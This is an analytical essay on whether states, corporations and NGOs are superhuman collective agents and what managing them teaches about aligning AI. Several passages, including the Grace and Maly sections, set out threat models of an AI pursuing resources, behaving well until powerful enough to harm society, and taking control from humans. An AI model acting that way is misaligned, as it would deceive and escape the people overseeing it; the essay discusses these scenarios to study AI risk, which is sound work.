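# Governments, Corporations and NGOs as Superhuman Collective Agents, and How Society Manages Them

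## What a collective agent is and how organisations came to be compared with superintelligence

A collective agent is an organisation that people treat as one actor, with aims, information and decisions of its own. People often say, for example, that France signed a treaty, Toyota recalled a car or Oxfam launched an appeal. The main kinds are states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). NGOs have a public or charitable purpose and belong neither to the state nor to profit-taking owners. Large collective agents do things that no single person could, such as carrying out a national census or building an airliner. Probably nobody inside a census office or an aircraft maker understands every part of the work.

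Some writers have concluded that governments and companies are already superintelligences. The term comes from the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Other writers do not apply the term to organisations, either because they doubt that a company is an intellect at all or because companies outperform people only in some domains. People have spent centuries working out how to restrain organisations more powerful than themselves. If the comparison holds, their successes and failures are some evidence about how to manage other agents that outmatch a human being.

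Alignment, another term from the AI debate, is how closely an agent's goals match what the people it serves or affects want. It depends on which people are considered. A bus company that cuts unprofitable evening routes may be closely aligned with its shareholders but hardly at all with its passengers.

### Legal personality

The law lets a group act as one body by giving it legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. A corporation can therefore own property, sign contracts, bring and defend lawsuits, and be prosecuted and punished for crimes, as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers notes in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). In many legal systems, a tennis club without legal personality cannot hold the lease on its courts, so a few members must sign for it, and the landlord pursues those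 members if the rent goes unpaid. Once the club incorporates, the club itself holds the lease and owes the rent.

Such a body can also outlive everyone in it, keeping its property, contracts and debts as members come and go. Kuipers calls corporate entities potentially immortal, though they can run out of money or be absorbed by a rival. He thinks their long life matters economically because compound interest becomes powerful only after several decades.

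A corporation is still not a person in the everyday sense. Kuipers finds the term "legal person" misleading and would prefer "legal agent". He notes that people usually trace the term's standing in American law to an 1886 Supreme Court case, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, but the statement that corporations are persons appears only in the headnote, a court reporter's commentary without legal force. Later decisions built on it anyway. Courts can also find it harder to know whom they are holding responsible, because corporations, unlike human beings, are not stable in number and identity. They can split, merge and own one another, and their owners can set up dummy companies to hide who is behind an act.

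Legal personality is also neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. A shell company that exists only as an entry in a register has full legal powers but no real aims or information, while a smuggling ring may plan and decide very effectively with no legal existence. Legal personality provides a name and address at which to hold a group responsible, whether or not the group is an agent.

### How states, firms and NGOs differ

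The three kinds of body differ in ways that affect who can influence them.

| | State | Firm | NGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security, law and public services for a population | Usually profit, through selling goods or services | A stated public or charitable aim |
| Owners | None; in a democracy, citizens choose who governs | Shareholders or partners | None; a board or trustees control it |
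| Funding | Taxes and borrowing | Sales, loans and investors' money | Donations, grants and fees |
| Exit | Emigration, which is costly and sometimes illegal | Customers buy elsewhere, staff resign, shareholders sell | Donors stop giving; the people it helps may have no alternative |

The last row probably matters most. A firm that treats its customers badly loses their money, at least where it has competitors. A state collects taxes whether or not people are satisfied. An NGO's donors pay for help that somebody else receives, so the people best placed to notice a failure have no payment to withhold. The categories also overlap, since governments own companies and some charities live mostly on government grants.

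### Hobbes and Wiener

The idea that an organisation is a kind of artificial creature is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of sovereign power, by comparing living bodies with clockwork and then describing the state as an "artificial man". In his description, sovereignty is the soul, officials are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move each member to do its duty. Counsellors are the memory, and laws are an artificial reason and will. Hobbes said that people made this creature for their own protection, and he thought it was larger and stronger than a natural man, but he did not claim that it was wiser than the people who made it.

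Three centuries later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), added a modern worry to the comparison. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954) he warned against handing decisions to machines without first examining the rules they act on. A machine that can learn, he wrote, is in no way bound to decide as its owners would have. He extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning government bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the parts are human.

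Wiener illustrated the danger with the monkey's paw, a talisman in a W. W. Jacobs story that grants wishes literally, with horrible results. An organisation may likewise do exactly what someone asked and leave that person regretting the request. This is close to what AI researchers now mean by misalignment, and Wiener applied it to offices and armies from the start. But he offered it only as a warning, and did not explain how an organisation reasons or what would count as evidence that it does.

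### Kuipers's argument that a firm is an intelligent agent

Kuipers thought the risk of intelligent robots taking over the world was very small, and he wanted to draw attention to artificial agents that people already live among. He took the definition of an agent from a leading AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and applied it to a corporation. The textbook defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and software takes in keystrokes and network packets and sends out files and packets.

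A corporation makes plans to pursue its goals and acts on the world by spending resources to carry out those plans. A for-profit firm's goal is typically to increase shareholder value, and its board of directors interprets progress towards that goal. Sales figures, market research and customer complaints would count as a firm's sensors, though Kuipers does not specify what those sensors are.

On his account, an intelligent agent must also represent knowledge and draw inferences from it. A firm keeps some of its knowledge in databases, reports and memos, which he calls external memory, but most of it is in the minds and skills of its employees. This includes the corporate culture, meaning the shared understanding of how things get done and how members have to behave to get on.

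Inference in a firm happens in two ways. Some follows fixed business processes, as when a bank puts a loan application through a set series of checks. Some begins with one person's decision, which other members test against the firm's goals, priorities and values before the firm acts.

Kuipers also needed to show that the agent is the firm itself and not just its boss. He accepts that a tiny company is in effect the same agent as the people who created it, and that a firm's independence from its creators comes in degrees. His example of a highly independent firm is Apple, which got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He argues that this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been one agent. He grants that the episode can be described as politics among senior managers, but thinks the politics was also how Apple made a decision, much as competing signals between neurons determine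 which neuron fires.

The textbook definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches on the boiler, so the argument depends mostly on the claims about knowledge and inference. A sceptic can point out that the knowledge is mostly in human heads and that much of the inference starts with a human decision. Kuipers compares a firm's members to the cells and organs of a body, but members, unlike cells, have their own careers to look after. The Apple case shows that Apple was not Jobs, but it is weaker evidence that Apple was anything more than the directors and managers who outvoted him. That question belongs to the theory of group agency, the philosophical study of when a group has beliefs and aims of its own.

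The argument does not depend on profit, so Kuipers could extend it beyond for-profit firms. He groups them with non-profit corporations, unions, governments large and small, and churches as "corporate entities", which he defines as legal constructs made up of other intelligent agents and able to act on their own behalf. A ministry or a diocese, like a car maker, has goals, files, procedures and long-serving staff who know how things work. Kuipers concedes that the boundary of the category is hard to draw and rests his case on large, lasting organisations.

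National governments fit the definition least well. It requires that others can sue the entity and that courts can punish it, but in many countries a person can sue the state only where its own law allows.

Kuipers argues that organisations are agents, but he does not say that they are superhuman, and some of his views count against that idea. He doubts that a corporation is conscious in any meaningful sense, and he does not think it can have a conscience without feelings such as shame or guilt. He also thinks that corporate entities lack imagination and that individual people are far better at envisioning a new design.

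### Bostrom, and the spread of the comparison after 2017

Before Kuipers wrote, Bostrom had already discussed whether organisations were superintelligent. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and said that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. His 2014 book, however, included collective superintelligence, a system composed of many smaller intellects, as one of three forms, alongside speed and quality. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on these forms, such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, which sounds much like a company. But Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than present human groups, as the introductory site AISafety.info points out.

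The research group AI Impacts takes the opposite position on existing groups in the title of its page *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*. The disagreement is partly about what to compare organisations with. Many organisations look superhuman at many tasks when compared with one person, but Bostrom's 2014 threshold for collectives starts from what the best organisations can already do.

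The comparison reached a wide public in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote about the technology industry's fear of superintelligent AI. Salon (2017) reported his claim that the industry's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* quotes a passage in which he found it ironic that people wanted to align AI with human goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. The same month, another science fiction writer, Charlie Stross, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing (2017), slow AIs are what results when people build machines that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration.

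Wiener and Kuipers had used the comparison to understand organisations, but Chiang and Stross used it to explain away a fear of computers. On this reading, executives dread runaway AI because they already run something similar. Within weeks, Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied that this was like arguing that the future will contain no fusion power plants because stars resemble them. The objection seems right, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that firms and AI systems share a mechanism, and the essay accepts that the similarities are real.

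### The principal-agent problem and the three tools

Economists call much of what worried Wiener the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting a better-informed agent to act in the interests of whoever appointed it. When someone takes a car to a garage, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. If the mechanic says the brakes need replacing, the owner cannot tell whether that is true, and the mechanic earns more if the owner believes it. The owner could pay for a second opinion, but would have the same doubt about the second mechanic.

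This problem recurs at each level of an organisation. Shareholders rely on directors, who rely on managers, who rely on staff; voters rely on ministers, who rely on officials. Kuipers describes the problem between shareholders and directors in American takeover law. When an outsider offers to buy a company, its directors may resist because the price is poor or because they want to keep their jobs, and the shareholders cannot easily tell which. Courts ordinarily presume that directors act in the company's interest. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court weakened that presumption for takeover defences and required directors to show that the bid was a real threat and their response reasonable. In *Revlon* (1986), it held that once a sale is inevitable, the directors must get the best price.

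Solving the principal-agent problem would not be enough to produce alignment in the wider sense, since a company whose directors served its shareholders perfectly could still poison a river. Societies therefore also try to influence organisations from outside, using three main tools. A reporting requirement is a legal duty to disclose specified information to a regulator or the public, such as a listed company's accounts. A specified mandate is a written statement of an organisation's purpose and powers, such as a charity's governing document. A prohibitive law, such as a ban on price-fixing, forbids an act whatever the organisation's purpose and sets a penalty for breaking it.

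Whether experience with these tools carries over to anything else depends on several disputed questions. Are organisations agents in their own right, or is "the company decided" shorthand for what some people in it did? If they are agents, are they superhuman, and at which tasks? Do reports, mandates and prohibitions change what organisations do, or mostly what they write down? Where the tools work, how much does that depend on conditions outside the organisation, such as a court it cannot overrule, or on the organisation being made up of people who can blow the whistle, resign or go to prison?

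## The view that organisations are superhuman agents already out of control

Some writers hold that large organisations already have the traits people fear in future AI: they are more capable than any person, their goals conflict with human welfare, and nobody can now correct them. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, summarises the reasoning in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across most kinds of thinking). In his summary, corporations outperform individuals at a range of cognitive tasks and pursue profit or shareholder value rather than humanity's overall goals, so a corporation is "a kind of misaligned superintelligence".

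That shows a mismatch of goals but not a loss of control, so the full argument needs more steps. Its proponents argue that organisations have narrow goals, and that competition removes the ones that fail to grow, whatever their founders intended. The survivors, they argue, outlast and outspend individuals, and use some of their money to change the laws and opinions that might restrain them. Most of these writers have companies in mind, though a few include states.

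### Narrow goals

People who hold this view usually compare organisations to the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that runs a factory with orders to make as many paperclips as possible, takes over the world's resources and eventually treats humans as an obstacle. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that people have already built such machines by giving companies one overriding command, to increase profits and shareholder value. He blames that command for fossil fuel companies' denial of climate change and drug companies' sale of opioids.

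O'Reilly also explains why executives and board members don't correct the goal. Their pay includes share options, which give them the same "reward function" (in AI, the score that a system learns to increase) as the company they are supposed to govern. A director who suspects that a profitable product is harming customers would lose money by acting on the suspicion.

Chiang blames corporations' complete lack of insight, which he defines as the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. He found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Corporate executives presumably have insight, but he thinks capitalism wears it away by asking them to replace their own idea of what is good with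 whatever the market decides.

This premise is truer of some companies than others. Kuipers says many firms do strictly maximise profit, but American law does not force them to. Directors may consider employees, customers or the environment if they can justify it by the long-term value to shareholders. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of his Leipzig talk, Stross (2018) concedes that real corporations have several goals, including expansion and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge. The paperclip machine is dangerous because paperclips are its only goal, so anyone who compares companies to it has to explain why profit overrides their other goals.

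### Selection for growth

Stross argues that a company needs revenue whether it exists to brew beer or sell life insurance. If it doesn't make money, it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. He calls this instrumental convergence, AI researchers' term for the tendency of agents with different final aims to seek the same means. In his example, Tesla is a battery maximiser and SpaceX an orbital payload maximiser, but money is as vital to both as breathing is to mammals.

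Kuipers makes the same point in Darwinian terms. Suppose a hundred companies start out with different policies, some generous to staff and neighbours and others intent on building up cash. After a few recessions the second group will probably make up more of the survivors, and new companies will copy the survivors. Kuipers contrasts these companies with robots, which people design and which may or may not have a survival drive. Selection among companies seems to me the most important step in the argument, because it shows how an organisation could come to put its own survival first without anyone in it choosing that goal.

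The stock market adds pressure to grow as well as to survive. An article in Salon (2026) attributes the pursuit of growth to how investors price shares, rather than to ideology alone. A share is a claim on future earnings, so its price falls sharply when a company stops growing. A standard formula values a share by dividing next year's dividend by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of £1, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth about £33. If only expected growth changes, falling to zero, the share is worth £12.50. Executives who hold share options have a reason to avoid such a fall, because their options would lose value.

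But selection only removes companies that make too little money, so a company can survive without making as much as possible. O'Reilly himself compares money in a business to petrol in a car, which the driver must not run out of but which is not the purpose of the trip. The less competition a company faces, the more freely it can pursue other aims. Chiang's main complaint about Google, Facebook and Amazon is that they face too little competition. If he is right, selection among rivals can't explain why those three behave badly, and their managers could choose to behave better.

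Selection might also favour decent conduct. Kuipers thinks that irresponsible companies may eventually lose out to responsible ones, although he expects this to happen slowly and many people to die in the meantime. The argument applies less well to states and charities. Badly run states seldom disappear, and competition among charities rewards good fundraising whether or not their work does any good.

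### Money, lifespan and influence

In *Emergences*, the inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) describes a feedback loop. Corporations are very good at gathering resources, which give them more power to invest in technology that helps them gather more. He thinks computers have strengthened the loop by allowing very large companies to hold together. They also put company policy into software, so an employee who wants to help a customer may be unable to bend a rule that is unkind or makes no sense.

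It is harder to say how far companies now outweigh states. Kuipers writes that Exxon and Halliburton negotiate with sovereign states as peers, weaker than a few and stronger than most. An opinion piece in Common Dreams claims that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are corporations. Such figures usually compare a company's sales with a country's national income or tax revenue, but sales include what the company pays its suppliers. They are also a poor measure of power, because a company can't tax or arrest people, however large its sales.

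The evidence on lifespan is mixed too. Corporations have no fixed lifespan, but Stross says that a typical company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. When he delivered the talk, he attributed this largely to companies buying one another. The assets may well survive inside the buyer, but few of these firms now outlive their customers, which weakens the claim that each one is an immortal agent patiently pursuing its ends.

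The claim that organisations change the rules that govern them is better supported. Hillis says that a corporation can follow the details of bills going through Congress as no individual can. According to O'Reilly, Purdue Pharma successfully lobbied regulators to limit the planned warnings to doctors about its opioid OxyContin, which it marketed as non-addictive. The company eventually faced consequences, but only after most of the damage was done.

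Stross's longest example is the car. Mass motoring needed fuel pipelines, suburbs and jaywalking laws, and each of these made life harder for pedestrians, buses and trams. No single company planned all of this. He says car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together form a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem", and cites the World Health Organization's estimate of about 1.25 million road deaths a year.

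Stross's example partly counts against his view, because he also says that regulation made cars much safer. He notes that seat belts were not standard in the 1950s and that cars had no crumple zones in the 1970s. But he thinks regulation works badly against bribery and against technology that changes faster than the law. Uber had operated for eight years and spread around the world by the time the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it was a taxi service.

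### Whether people are still in control

Kuipers describes what he calls a dystopian view, in which human beings and corporations are two intelligent species competing for control of the economy and politics. People would survive, as chickens and dairy cows do, but in subjugation. Human beings wrote the laws that create corporations and could in principle rewrite them, but Kuipers asks whether they still have the power to, now that corporations can influence the vote. He takes the worry seriously but does not think this future is inevitable.

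Hillis goes further and argues that no individual can control such a body. He relies on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Hillis states as a rule that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. In the law's simplest version, a controller with R possible responses to D possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D divided by R. With twelve disturbances and four responses, at least three outcomes remain possible.

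This shows that a chief executive can't determine everything a large company does, but not that the company is beyond control, because the number of responses needed depends on how precise the control has to be. A driver with a steering wheel and two pedals can keep a car on the road without controlling every moving part in the engine. The result also doesn't rule out control by other organisations, such as a regulator with thousands of staff.

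Rostcheck makes the boldest claim, that organisations, which he calls "aggregate intelligences", rather than people, generally control society. He argues that an organisation's culture selects and shapes its leaders, so its character persists when similar leaders replace them. As evidence, he says that whoever controls a society reshapes it for their own benefit, and that corporations want compliant workers, so they reward people for moving away from their families and press governments for convenient tax and immigration policies.

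I don't think this evidence is enough. A worker who moves to another city for better pay serves her employer's interests and perhaps also her own. Rostcheck's history of American business also includes a period when people resisted by forming trade unions and using the federal government to break up Standard Oil. He describes them as recruiting a more powerful organisation over which they had more control. If they could do that, they had some control over society, although they had to act together to use it.

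### What the view implies about AI

Miles observes that people who accept that corporations are misaligned superintelligences disagree, mostly along political lines, about what follows. Some conclude that fears about AI are misplaced. Chiang traces those fears to the technology industry's own conduct and would rather people worried about market dominance. In 2021 he also doubted that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves indefinitely. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes his view that most anxieties about technology are really about how capitalism will use it.

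*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes a more recent and narrower argument. It opposes pausing AI research, arguing that a pause would not address the underlying social problems.

Others expect AI to follow the path that corporations took. O'Reilly argues that because companies build and own AI systems, the systems will inherit corporate objectives unless those objectives change. Schneier on Security's *AI and Trust* (2025) describes a progression from governments to corporations to AI, and warns that people will mistake AI for a friend, as they already do with brands. Kuipers can imagine a company that automates until it has no workers or even shareholders.

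Stross belongs partly in both groups. He dismisses runaway self-improving AI as a religious story, but Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* interprets him as presenting the history of corporations as a template for future machines. Common Dreams says the futurists are right to worry about AI but have overlooked the danger from corporations.

The second conclusion fits the argument better. The origin of a fear does not determine whether it is justified, which was roughly Slate Star Codex's reply to Chiang. Chiang was also judging the AI of 2017, when his example of an impressive system was a program that played Go. And if competition gives companies goals that nobody chose, replacing employees with software removes some of the people who might have refused to pursue those goals.

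### The gains in human welfare

People can think organisations are superhuman without thinking they are harmful. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl counts corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligences already around us, and his complaint is about engineers separating AI from people.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised the main objection in the discussion after Hillis's talk. She found it convincing that corporations and nation states became agents of this kind with industrialisation, but pointed out that, on average, people then became healthier and had fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to conflict with people's. Hillis replied that this depends on the balance of power, which he thinks technology may be shifting towards large companies.

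Tim Maly had already offered another reply in 2013, in Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He grants that profit-seeking firms have broadly added a lot of value to the world. But he suggests that for a long time what was profitable was only roughly the same as what was good for people. On his account, companies made the most money by selling people useful things until they were strong enough to make more by reshaping the world to suit themselves. Past benefits are therefore limited reassurance, since an AI that behaved well only until it had the power to do otherwise would leave a similar record.

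That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the past gains as proof of safety, but it is much weaker evidence that the change has happened. Maly gives no date or measure for the change, and says he put the thoughts together hastily. American life expectancy did fall between 2014 and 2017, partly because of drug overdoses, which fits the Purdue case, but a few bad years in one country do not show a general reversal. The long-run gains also do not show that companies deserve the credit, since clean water, vaccination and factory laws contributed too.

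### Evidence that would count against the view

The selection argument predicts that organisations which put other aims above profit will shrink or disappear when they compete with those that don't. Large exceptions that last for decades would count against it. Common Dreams, while arguing for reform, cites Mondragon, a worker-owned Spanish cooperative that had revenues above €12 billion. One success could be luck, so a proper test would check whether such firms fail more often than ordinary companies of the same age in the same industry.

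If companies are already out of control, they should usually defeat or weaken laws that cost them money. The claim would be doubtful if legislatures regularly passed such laws despite an industry's united opposition and the industry then changed its behaviour. Public restraint had real effects in the cases of car safety rules and the break-up of Standard Oil. The most useful cases would be those where nearly every large company disagreed with most voters, because a law that half of an industry wanted is weak evidence about who is in control.

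Someone who holds this view could reply that in each case one organisation merely restrained another. But then no successful regulation could count as evidence against the view. The view would also no longer support the claim that people have lost control, since voters may have been directing the organisation that did the restraining.

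## The view that society already manages superhuman agents and can learn from how it does so

Some writers agree that states and companies are powerful artificial agents but draw a more hopeful conclusion. People have lived with such agents for centuries, and the agents' aims have only partly matched those of the people around them. Yet people have kept most of the benefits and limited the harm through elections, courts, audits, criminal law and other means. On this view, the break-up of Standard Oil is an example of successful management.

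If this view is right, anyone worried about a new kind of powerful agent has a long record to study. That record includes wars and financial crashes, but the view requires only that people can usually correct organisations before the damage becomes permanent.

### Runciman's first handover

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that people have already handed much of the control over their lives to artificial agents. These agents are the modern state, built from the seventeenth century onwards, and the modern corporation, built in the eighteenth and nineteenth. Runciman calls the resulting transformation "the First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a moment when machines change what it is to be human. Economic growth, fairly stagnant for millennia, took off, and life expectancy more than doubled. He claims only that states and corporations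 facilitated the change, and lists science, industry, capitalism and luck among the other explanations people give.

He thinks modern organisations have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome, mainly because people can copy them. Older political and economic arrangements were very hard to move from one place to another, while modern ones can work with whatever people and places they have. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have little else in common, but both have prospered with the modern form of state and company.

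Runciman finds this robustness in Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* during a civil war and thought that groups tended to be stupider than their members. Hobbes preferred monarchy, but a monarch might be a fool, so the state had to function whoever was in charge. Runciman concludes that a state has "superagency" and not superintelligence. It is no smarter than the people in it, but its decisions have effects on a scale no person could match. He points out that in any group, some members can do the thinking while others supply the strength. When Qatar built stadiums for the 2022 World Cup, architects made decisions together, while migrant labourers did the physical work and had no say.

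If he is right, this may partly explain why people have been able to manage states. A judge or voter of ordinary intelligence can understand the reasons for a new tax without being able to collect it. But his point would also make the history of states a poorer guide to managing agents that can outthink people.

According to a report on his book quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman also compares the state to a general AI, because it serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, because it serves particular ones. A government may defend borders, run schools and settle disputes, while a company may just run ferries. The state gives companies limited freedom to do things it does not want to do itself.

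Governments go wrong by becoming exploitative and corrupt, while companies use their independence to make their own rules, which undermines social stability. Runciman thinks people feel both free and secure only when states and companies balance each other. He calls this balance the "narrow corridor", a term from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James A. Robinson. The lesson for managing powerful agents is that no single design keeps them safe, and that much depends on which other agents can restrain them.

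Runciman thinks the first handover has turned out badly in some respects. He blames states and corporations for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage, and says that they could still kill everyone. He also worries that states, corporations and AI systems might learn to cooperate and leave people out. He says that states and corporations have not entirely escaped their human make-up so far, but that thinking machines may change that. *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), a notice from the Technical University of Munich, concludes that societies must adapt the checks and balances they use on governments and corporations to work for AI.

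### The state as a working model

Elsner (2025), in *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, applies this history to problems in AI research. Elsner thinks the best candidates for a practical superintelligence are systems of many cooperating agents, and that states are a precedent for them. A state combines very different intelligences, such as those of generals, tax clerks and epidemiologists, to reach goals that none could reach alone. People who debate artificial superintelligence tend to assume that nothing like it has ever existed, so they try to predict its behaviour from first principles.

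States also have the problems that AI researchers worry about. They have principal-agent problems, and they show the same instrumental convergence that Stross found in companies' need for money. A theocracy and a trading republic have different goals, but both seek tax revenue, secure borders and an army.

Elsner argues that political philosophy therefore already contains possible solutions, along with reasons to doubt some that AI researchers have proposed. One possible solution is the liberal idea of checks and balances, which divides power so that each holder needs the cooperation of others. For example, a president who wants a war may need the legislature to fund it, and a court may strike down the president's orders.

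The other restraint is legitimacy as the political philosopher Hannah Arendt understood it. She thought that a government's power comes from people acting together, and lasts only while enough of them continue to support it. Weapons can't replace that support, because somebody has to agree to use them. The plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 had formal command of the army and the police, but could not make enough people obey. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

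How strongly legitimacy restrains a state probably depends on how much the state needs its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this point about labour, taxes and military service, and notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. It adds that states living on oil revenue can become more independent of their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. This suggests that the restraint weakens when a state depends less on its people, and does not come simply from good constitutions.

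Elsner similarly uses the model to warn that computers could reduce the number of people involved in a state's decisions, which would leave fewer people able to refuse. Competition gives each state a reason to build such systems. So although the state is a model of how people restrain a powerful agent, it is also one of the most likely causes of that restraint failing.

### Grace's argument about corporations

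In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace sets out the argument that superhuman AI will probably cause a catastrophe, then tests it by restating it with corporations in place of AI systems. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.)

The original argument begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and a system that pursues its goals inconsistently has some reason to become more consistent. Corporations seem to fit this description, since investors pay for companies that pursue goals, and a company whose departments work against one another wastes money.

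The next step in the argument is that these goals will probably be disastrous. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek control over resources, and a future that leaves out something people value may be worth very little. Harmful goals can also be useful for a time. Grace gives the example of an AI told only to maximise a company's revenue, which might serve the company well until the AI was powerful enough to harm society openly. Much the same example applies to the company itself, and nobody has a reliable way to give a corporation exactly the goals they want it to have.

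The last step in the restated argument is that such agents could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, through a leap in technology or strategy, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources. Large companies already have far more resources than almost any individual. The argument's conclusion is that corporations will probably bring about a future roughly as bad as an empty universe.

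Grace accepts that this points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally regard those problems as a threat to human existence. If the premises are about as true of corporations as of AI systems, but the conclusion is false of corporations, the original argument has a gap. She concedes that a couple of parts of the argument do not apply to corporations, but does not think they are essential. One is presumably the claim that machine learning may produce goals nobody intended.

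Grace also anticipates the replies that corporations may not have destroyed the world because they consist of people who can rein them in, because they are not clever enough, or because they don't pursue their goals coherently. She responds that the case for AI catastrophe should then mention these differences and show that AI systems lack the same limits. This doesn't prove that AI is safe, and Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. A defender of the original argument could answer that software, unlike a corporation, need not contain anyone who can object.

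Elsewhere in the essay she suggests why imperfect agents might be tolerable. An agent can tend towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She imagines AI systems that plan and forecast, like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but do not try to manipulate everybody's brains. Taking over the world would also take enormous resources, so it is not sensible for most goals.

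Incentives also help. Grace says that even particularly evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. Societies can therefore live with agents whose values they would never choose, as long as those agents stand to lose by behaving badly. She thinks this probably works for a smaller range of values when the agents are more capable. One likely reason is that an agent that hides its conduct well has less to fear from a fine.

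### Self-improvement without an explosion

Another argument uses organisations to question the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would get better at designing and so keep improving itself, faster each time. Organisations already try to make themselves more intelligent. A company can reorganise its management, hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research. If it writes better software for tracking its mistakes, it can use that software to find the next improvement. Yet companies have improved gradually, and many large ones have stalled or gone bankrupt.

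Grace points out that a feedback loop can run at very different speeds. Technology has long helped people improve technology, but that alone did not produce a sudden explosion. The disagreement depends on how much each round of improvement adds compared with the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. If each later round instead adds 20% more than the one before, the tenth round alone adds about 52 points and the total has no limit.

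History suggests that companies' returns usually shrink, perhaps because a larger staff needs more coordination. That may not be true of software. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and training their replacements takes years, whereas engineers can copy and edit a program in hours. Companies are also starting to use software to improve software. The legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a December 2025 statement by the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that Claude Code had written all of his contributions to it over the previous thirty days. If software does more of the work of improvement, companies' past rate of improvement becomes weaker evidence of their future rate.

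Not everyone who compares organisations with self-improving AI finds the comparison reassuring. If organisations are already superhuman, compete for computing power and have aims unlike people's, then improving slowly does not make them friendly. Someone could accept all of this and worry more about organisations than about computers.

### Harmless, or dangerous but manageable

Grace's argument is weaker when applied to governments instead of companies. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much larger and more powerful than any company. The biggest AI risks should come from the most powerful AI systems, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations. The argument's conclusion is not obviously false for governments, which have fought two world wars and several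 of which have nuclear weapons.

Organisations have therefore not proved harmless, and the remaining claim is that they are dangerous but manageable. If that is right, people had good reason to worry about powerful agents with imperfect aims, and the work of restraining them made a difference. Anyone who accepts this claim has no reason to relax about a new kind of agent, and some reason to start building restraints early.

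Even the claim that these agents can be managed is hard to establish from survival alone. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would still be about 44%. At 3% a year it would be about 8%, so the record is evidence against a risk that high, but we cannot use it to distinguish good management from moderately good luck. Also, if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study the record.

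There is better evidence that society manages these agents in cases where people noticed a harm, changed the rules and saw the harm diminish, as they did with car safety. But people usually change the rules only after a first failure, which works only if that failure is survivable. Grace is suitably cautious about the present, saying that people and organised groups can keep the problems under control "for some definition of 'under control'".

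### Kolt's assessment of the law

Kolt considers the same history when discussing whether human law could govern superhuman AI. Lawmakers wrote most human law with human beings in mind. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most criminal offences require a guilty mind. AI agents might obey every existing rule and still cause destruction through the combined effect of huge numbers of small, individually harmless decisions.

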